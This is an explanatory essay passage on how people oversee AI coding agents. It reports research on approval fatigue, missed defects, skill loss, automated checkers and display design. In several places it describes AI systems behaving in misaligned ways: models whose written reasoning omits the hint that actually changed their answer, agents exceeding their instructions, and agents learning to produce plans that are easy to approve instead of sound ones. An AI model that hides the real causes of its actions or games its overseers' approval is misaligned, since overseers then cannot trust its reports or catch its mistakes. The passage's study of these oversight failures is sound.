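An agent can explain its actions fluently, but the explanation may not match the cause. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints in questions and looked at cases where a model changed its answer to follow the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39%. Newer models may differ. An overseer who relies on such an explanation could become confident in a false understanding, as the crew at Kegworth did when the shaking stopped.

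One person may also oversee many agents. Suppose each of ten agents asks for approval every five minutes, and each request takes two minutes to check. The overseer then has 20 minutes of checking to do every five minutes, so the ratio of time required to time available is 4.

### How well people check an agent's work

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues had 36 people each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, one that passed the automatic checks. For example, one program ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Participants could expose this by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

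Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in each check, using stages that correspond roughly to Endsley's levels.

| Where the check broke down | Failures | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|
| Never produced evidence of the defect | 34 | Level 1 |
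| Produced evidence but didn't recognise the defect | 5 | Level 2 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 | None (a failure of response) |

The first row accounts for 79% of the failures, slightly more than the Level 1 share in Endsley's aviation studies. But it is debatable whether these were failures of perception, because participants could see the defect only if they ran the right test or read the code closely, and choosing the right test requires some idea of what could go wrong. Participants relied on the compulsory check alone in only six of the 34 cases. More often, they reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work.

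Participants moved on when they were satisfied, so these results do not show the effects of time pressure. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though they may have spent some of the extra time fixing it. Feedback seems to have helped, as the share of defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51% after they saw their results for the first three tasks.

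*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that set out to double its output with AI. The number of proposed changes per reviewer doubled, and human reviewers increasingly approved them without comment. Yet developers did not reverse changes more often than before. Lighter review may have been enough, perhaps because automated reviewers had taken over much of the work, or the defects may not have surfaced yet.

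*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured how often a second person reviewed changes to open-source AI projects. The rate was about 80% for changes without signs of AI. It was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for changes with signs of AI, but this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. The rate fell below 30% for people running fleets of agents, so the number of agents per person may matter more than whether AI wrote the code.

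### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention to permission requests after approving many of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

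Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline fits approval fatigue, although it could also arise because people who approve quickly get through more requests. About 83% approved the command even early on, so fatigue can't be the main explanation for the approvals. Some testers may not have understood the command, and others may not have cared because they were working in a test environment rather than on their own code.

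Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. This is little evidence of how closely they pay attention, because if 97% of requests are safe, a perfect overseer would approve 97% of them. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which is more informative. It suggests that they engage more with a few large decisions than with many small ones, although plans may also need correcting more often than single commands do.

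Knowing about the risks does not seem to make developers more careful. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were only slightly less likely to do so (61%, compared with 67% of the rest). These are self-reports from volunteers, so the comparisons are more useful than the exact percentages.

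The evidence on time pressure comes mainly from interviews. Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* said they skipped review when they were short of time, and Dissanayake and colleagues heard much the same from the people they interviewed. Neither the programming experiment nor Anthropic's experiment varied the time available, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### Loss of skill

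An overseer who rarely does the work may gradually lose the knowledge needed to judge it, as Bainbridge warned about plant operators. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied this in Polish clinics where doctors had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% of patients examined without AI afterward. The study covered 1,443 patients, but the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so other changes may have affected the result.

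Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised experiment in which 52 developers learned to use an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for those without one. This shows people failing to gain a skill rather than losing one, but an overseer new to the work may end up without the skill all the same.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents wears down the abilities that overseeing requires. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which a company trains its agents on approvals from tired overseers, and the agents learn to produce plans that are easy to approve instead of plans that are sound. This is a position paper that draws on other people's research, with no new experiment.

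They consider the objection that people will adapt, as people did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, while an agent acts. This difference is a good reason not to count on adaptation, but it doesn't show that skills will decline. Neither the colonoscopy study nor the library experiment measured how well people oversee agents.

### Can a person intervene in time?

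These findings lend support to an argument against relying on human overseers:

1. An overseer can intervene effectively only with awareness at all three levels.
2. Agents act faster than people can build that awareness.
3. Therefore real-time human oversight fails.

Whether an overseer needs all three levels depends on the intervention. Someone who notices that cleanup.py will change the live database can refuse it without knowing anything about refunds. Pilots with unreliable airspeed readings likewise set a safe nose angle before they work out the fault. Interrupting an agent partway through a task is riskier. Stopping the deletion after ten minutes would save 600,000 orders, but stopping an agent that is moving records between databases might leave them split between the two. The overseer would need all three levels to suggest the archive instead.

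*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues that an overseer needs control as well as understanding. An employee who foresees the damage still can't prevent it without the authority to stop the script.

The claim about speed is true of an agent that acts without asking. An agent that deletes 1,000 orders a second will delete 30,000 if its overseer looks away for 30 seconds. But software, unlike an aircraft, can usually wait. An agent that has asked for permission does nothing until someone answers, so any time pressure comes from the overseer's other work, the employer's deadlines or the number of agents. The programming experiment suggests that people often fail to build awareness even when they have time.

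The conclusion is too broad even if both premises are true. Overseers who catch 39% of defects still prevent some harm, and much oversight does not happen in real time. Gaube and colleagues also describe systemic oversight, in which developers study results over days or weeks and redesign the system, and compliance oversight, in which officers enforce regulations and contracts. The argument is still a strong reason not to rely mainly on someone watching every step to prevent fast, irreversible harm.

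### Four ways to make oversight easier

The simplest response is to slow the agents down. If the ten agents each asked for approval every 20 minutes instead of every five, the ratio of time required to time available would fall from 4 down to 1. But the company would lose much of the speed it wanted from the agents, and overseers may not use the extra time to check. The drivers in Tan and Zhang's experiment did not keep gaining awareness as their lead time grew.

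Another response is to require approval only for consequential steps. If an overseer receives 60 requests a day and each takes four minutes to check properly, checking them all takes four hours. If only three are consequential, checking just those takes 12 minutes. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

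Somebody then has to decide which steps are consequential, and steps that look harmless can do harm in combination. An agent might copy a customer list into a folder and later upload the whole folder to a public website. An overseer who sees only three requests a day also knows little about what the agent has been doing when each one arrives, which is the out-of-the-loop problem again.

Companies can also make actions reversible, so that a wrong approval does less harm and the overseer's projection matters less. For example, the agent could archive the cancelled orders instead of deleting them. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission requests show whether the user can undo an action. Some actions, such as leaking a password or sending an email, can't be reversed. Someone must also notice a mistake early, because undoing an old change can destroy newer work, as when restoring the shop's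 backup lost 1,800 orders.

The fourth reply is to have other AI systems check or summarise the agent's work. Anthropic's auto mode, in which an AI model checks each action in place of the user, blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment (89%). Anthropic was testing its own product, but 89% is far higher than the testers' 13.6%. Adding a human check would have helped little, because the testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. If the two kinds of check were independent, the testers would have been expected to catch about 16 (0.136 × 116).

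Automated checks can fail at Level 2. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, auto mode missed 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checking model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised the action. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) found a similar pattern with code that looked right but was wrong. In 163 reviews, the AI reviewer named a specific functional concern and passed the code anyway.

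AI reviewers may also share blind spots with the agents they check, especially if both use related models. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) raised this possibility but had no data to test it. An overseer who reads only a summary can't perceive what it leaves out. METR's investigators had so much material that they delegated much of their analysis to what they called "often-unreliable AI agents".

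### Displays based on the three levels

If overseers must approve some actions, better approval requests could give them more of the information they need. In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a model for this called Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency. At Level 1, the display shows the agent's goal, plan and current action. At Level 2, it shows the agent's reasoning and constraints, and at Level 3, the expected outcome and how uncertain it is. For the shop, the request might read "Delete 1.2 million cancelled orders from the live database", followed by the reason and a warning that customers would be unable to place orders for 20 minutes.

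Joseph Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested the model with people who directed unmanned vehicles while an agent recommended plans. Participants judged the recommendations more accurately when the display covered more levels, and their workload and response time didn't increase significantly. A 2022 review of 17 experiments by Koen van de Merwe and colleagues found that such displays had generally promising effects on awareness and performance. But Julia Wright and colleagues found that although seeing an agent's reasoning made people less complacent, adding details that made the situation ambiguous made them more complacent.

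In most of these tests, the agents had narrow tasks and the researchers had designed their explanations. A coding agent writes its own explanation, which may be wrong, so a Level 2 display could make a bad request more convincing. Information taken directly from the database, such as its name and the number of rows affected, would be safer to show.

Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah (2022) applied the levels to explainable AI, methods for showing people why an AI system behaves as it does. Under their framework, explanations should cover what the system did, why it did it, and what it would do next or in other circumstances. They also proposed testing explanations with questions adapted from SAGAT. For a coding agent, an experimenter could hide the screen and ask the person overseeing it which database the next command will change. The paper provides no evidence that these explanations improve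 oversight.

In a 2023 paper on human-AI teams, Endsley separated transparency, which helps people understand and predict a system while it is working, from explainability, which helps them build a mental model of it over time. The distinction matters when time is short, because an explanation that takes five minutes to read may help with next week's decision but not with one due in a minute. In *Ironies of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she also warned that the more naturally an AI system communicates, the harder it is for people to judge whether to trust it. Both are theory and review papers.

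### The EU's oversight duty

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Some of the abilities it lists for overseers correspond to parts of Endsley's model.

| What overseers must be able to do | Nearest part of the model |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Mental model and Level 1 |
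| Interpret its output correctly | Level 2 |
| Remain aware that people tend to rely on such systems too much | None (knowledge about oneself) |
| Disregard, override or reverse its output, or stop it safely | The decision and response |

The list has no separate item for projection, although an overseer often needs it to decide whether to stop a system. It also sets no minimum time for a decision and requires no test of what overseers know. A company could give its staff training, a clear display and a stop button, and still have overseers who approve most of the dangerous commands. It could check this by planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the overseers catch, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend.

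The duty covers high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, so it probably wouldn't apply to the shop's coding agent. It was due to take effect for most of these uses on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed it shortly before then. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new date is 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.
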